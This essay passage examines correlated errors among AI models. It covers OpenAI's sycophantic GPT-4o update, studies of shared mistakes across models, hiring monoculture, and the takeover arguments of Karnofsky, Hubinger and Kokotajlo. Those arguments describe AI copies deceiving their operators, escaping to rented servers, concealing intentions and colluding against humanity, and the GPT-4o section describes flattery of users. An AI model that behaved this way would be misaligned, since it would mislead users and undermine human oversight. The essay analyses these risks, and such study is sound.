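OpenAI had tested the update before release. It did well in automated tests, and the safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

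OpenAI's A/B test, a form of gradual release, failed because it measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery makes people like replies more. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The fault was more serious because the model was so general. A tendency to agree with the user affects advice on business plans, quarrels and medicines alike. The model's generality also made the fault harder to anticipate. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. People can use a general model in a new way without telling the developer, so the developer's tests may not yet cover that use.

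Central control also made the repair quick. OpenAI replaced the faulty version for everyone in about a day, whereas a carmaker that issues a recall has to wait for owners to bring their cars in. OpenAI could not have done this if users had downloaded the model's weights and were running their own copies.

### Shared errors and independent ones

Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together, for instance because they have a common cause. Suppose ten users ask the same question, and each user's system gets 1 percent of questions wrong. In one case, all ten use the same model, which gives them the same answer. In the other, they use ten systems whose errors are independent.

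| | One shared model | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong answers per question | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one user gets a wrong answer | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten get a wrong answer | 1% | 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰ |

Sharing a model concentrates errors on fewer occasions, with more errors each time, but does not raise their average number. This matters little when the harm from each error just adds up, but a great deal when people rely on one another as a check. Ten bad translations do about as much harm together as apart, whereas a patient who asks a second doctor gains nothing if both doctors consult the same model and accept its answer.

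Real systems fall between these extremes. Copies of a model can give different answers, because there is some randomness in how they choose words, and different models may share weaknesses. Statisticians summarise this with an effective number of independent answers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten answers count as ten independent answers, and if ρ is 1, they count as one.

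*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions about quantities that people can only estimate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two replies was better.

| Source of the answers | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of independent answers |
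|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one open-weight model, estimating | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different open-weight models, estimating | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 10 judges built from five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In the estimation study, a team of thirty copies had a typical error only 1.7 percent smaller than a single copy's. If the copies' errors had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. The reduction was small because the copies shared the model's usual error on each question, not because they influenced one another before answering. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let them debate for three rounds, their disagreement shrank by 93 percent but the shared part of the error stayed the same, so near-unanimous agreement among the copies was poor evidence that they were right.

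These models had at most 72 billion parameters and the questions were very hard for them, so the figure of 1.1 may not apply to stronger models on easier work. The three leading models in the other study were 91 to 93 percent accurate. If two judges each err on 8 percent of cases independently, both err on 0.64 percent. A correlation of 0.56 raises this to about 4.8 percent, or about 7.4 times as often. This is close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues found for these judges.

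### Do different models make different mistakes?

A cautious firm might buy models from several companies and hope that one catches another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind, suggests that this offers less protection than the number of models implies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

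Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, competition between developers will give less protection against shared errors as models improve.

Later studies in particular professions found something similar:

- In medicine, *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven systems a small set of difficult real cases. On 9 of its 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option.
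- In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong agreed on the wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.
- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research.

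The comparison with people may make the models look worse than they are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation can come from the events themselves. A misleading question or a mistake in the answer key will also make good models err together. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for how hard each item was for smaller models. On their main dataset, the correlation between leading models barely changed, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain it.

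Some measurements are lower. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies and found a correlation of 0.43 with one grading method and 0.21 with another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one pair, Claude and Gemini, had almost independent errors (a correlation of 0.12), while a group of weaker performers had an average correlation of 0.90.

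*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) helps explain why some pairs of models share many more wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou estimated how alike 38 models were by compressing their raw replies to open-ended prompts, since two texts compress better together when they contain the same patterns. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the least similar pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

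A buyer can therefore get some protection by choosing models that behave differently, but should test whether this helps on its own work. A vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right in 93 percent of cases on one dataset, slightly better than the average judge. On another dataset, the vote was right in 68 percent of cases, slightly worse than the average judge's 71 percent.

### Hiring with one algorithm

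Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Hiring is the usual example. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can normally try another, but if every employer screens applicants with the same model, the second application may fail for the same reason as the first.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions and 20 language models. In one experiment, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If all the firms used one model, they would pick the same quarter, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent still got no interview. Some of these people may have been unsuited to the job,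 so the 20 percent figure does not measure how many were treated unfairly.

The results are less one-sided when firms have a fixed number of vacancies. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so the choice of model affected who was hired but had little effect on how many. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the few it favoured received several offers and could choose. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job, whereas it increased the chance sevenfold when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore reduces the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere, but it also makes persistence less useful to someone the model underrates.

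In the simulated markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, which more often missed the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best with the latest models from five companies, although these shared more errors than a random selection of models did. Accuracy can therefore matter more to employers than diversity among models. The simulations don't include applicants' later job searches, where a shared mistake could do the most harm by excluding the same person year after year.

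### A population of copies

The largest claims about copying concern future systems. Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes starts from his estimate that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. An AI system can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely.
2. Its developer can run copies equal in number to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.
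3. The copies can earn money, rent more chips and learn to use chips more efficiently, so that they eventually number in the billions.
4. Some of them can find servers that people are unable to shut down, for example by recruiting human allies or deceiving the company that runs them.
5. The copies share a goal that conflicts with human interests and work together to achieve it.

Karnofsky concludes that such a population could defeat all of humanity combined. He assumes the fifth premise for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. His conclusion is therefore about what the systems could do if they tried, and critics who think AI will have no such goal are disputing a different claim.

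Current evidence bears mainly on the first three premises. Today's models fall short of the first, since they still fail at many whole projects and learn little from experience. The second requires hundreds of millions of copies, but a leading company in 2025 probably had enough chips for tens of millions at most. The limited supply of chips and power is also an obstacle to the third. Karnofsky expects trouble even if people deliberately run few AI systems, because one that escaped could rent the unused computers. In 2026 such a system would have found computers scarce and prices rising, although it could have outbid other customers if its work were valuable enough.

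Karnofsky also considers the objection that rival companies and governments would use their own AI to restrain any single system. He replies that this would not help if AI systems with different owners sided with one another against people. That may be true, but it makes the fifth premise much harder to satisfy. Copies of one model might share a goal because they share weights, but systems from competing developers would need some other reason to cooperate. A tendency to choose the same wrong answer in an exam is very weak evidence that they have such a reason.

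Gradual release is a partial safeguard. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations, but a system that behaved well until it had a good opportunity to misbehave could pass through every stage of release without showing a problem. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success.

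### Will the systems be alike?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the AI systems in use will probably be very similar during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expects training to cost so much more than running a model that most organisations will use copies of an existing system. Rivals that train their own will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to build later ones, which will tend to inherit their properties.

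If Hubinger is right, either nearly all advanced systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned, which makes it less likely that good AI will protect people from bad AI. He also expects similar systems to cooperate easily. Misaligned ones could wait and act together, so people might get no early warning, and a great deal would depend on aligning the first system.

One objection is that systems can share a design and still differ in their goals, since companies fine-tune them on different data for different tasks. Hubinger accepts that fine-tuning matters up to a point, but thinks that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a particular task without changing whether it is aligned. Recent evidence counts against this view. The GPT-4o update changed only the later stages of training, yet it altered the model's manner with everyone. The experiments on emergent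 misalignment also count against it, although the researchers chose harmful data on purpose, and ordinary fine-tuning may have much less effect.

Another objection is that similarity does not guarantee cooperation. People are built much alike and still go to war. Even identical copies of a model can have incompatible goals if each pursues something for itself or its own user. For example, a buyer and a seller could each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, and their instructions would give the two copies opposing goals. Hubinger agrees that some such conflict would remain, but considers it less dangerous than conflict between aligned and misaligned systems.

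His point about warnings can also work in people's favour. A misaligned system may be too clumsy to hide its intentions, and sharing weights with a million other copies would not make it better at hiding them. If investigators catch one copy, they have good reason to suspect all the rest.

Studies have found that more accurate models make more of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, which gives some support to Hubinger's forecast that models will be similar. However, these studies measured answers to test questions, not goals.

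### Millions of copies, few minds

Kokotajlo argues from the same fact that a few AI systems could hold most of the power. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems. If those systems were superintelligent, he said, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything, including what armies of robots did and what people read on their phones.

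He adds that nobody currently decides what values those minds have, because researchers don't know how to specify them reliably. Solving that problem would create another, because the heads of a few companies, by his estimate between one and perhaps a hundred people, could then choose those values for everyone.

Whether a million copies amount to one mind depends on what makes minds distinct. Each copy has its own instructions, files and history, and can do different work. But copies with the same weights may still share blind spots and lean the same way on matters that their instructions leave open. The estimation study gives this some support, since thirty copies were worth little more than one. By the same measure, even ten minds could be too many to count, because thirty answers from different models were worth fewer than two. However, the study gave every copy the same prompt, and it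 tested judgement about quantities, not values. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy a different prompt, the copies together seemed to do slightly better, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

A more practical objection is that users in 2026 could choose among more than a handful of systems. Several companies had models near the frontier, and open models were only months behind. Kokotajlo thinks this will not last without international coordination, because large data centres and training runs have such an advantage over small ones. The cost of the largest data centres supports him on that point. But his conclusion also requires people to hand their decisions over to AI, and most firms in the surveys have not come close to doing so.

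Kokotajlo thinks a world of millions of small, independent AI projects is unlikely. He would accept a few dominant systems if the public could vote on the values that developers give them. In its first post on the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI conceded that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people. It promised a choice of several personalities and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Users would have some choice in how the model talks to them, but OpenAI would still decide which personalities to offer.
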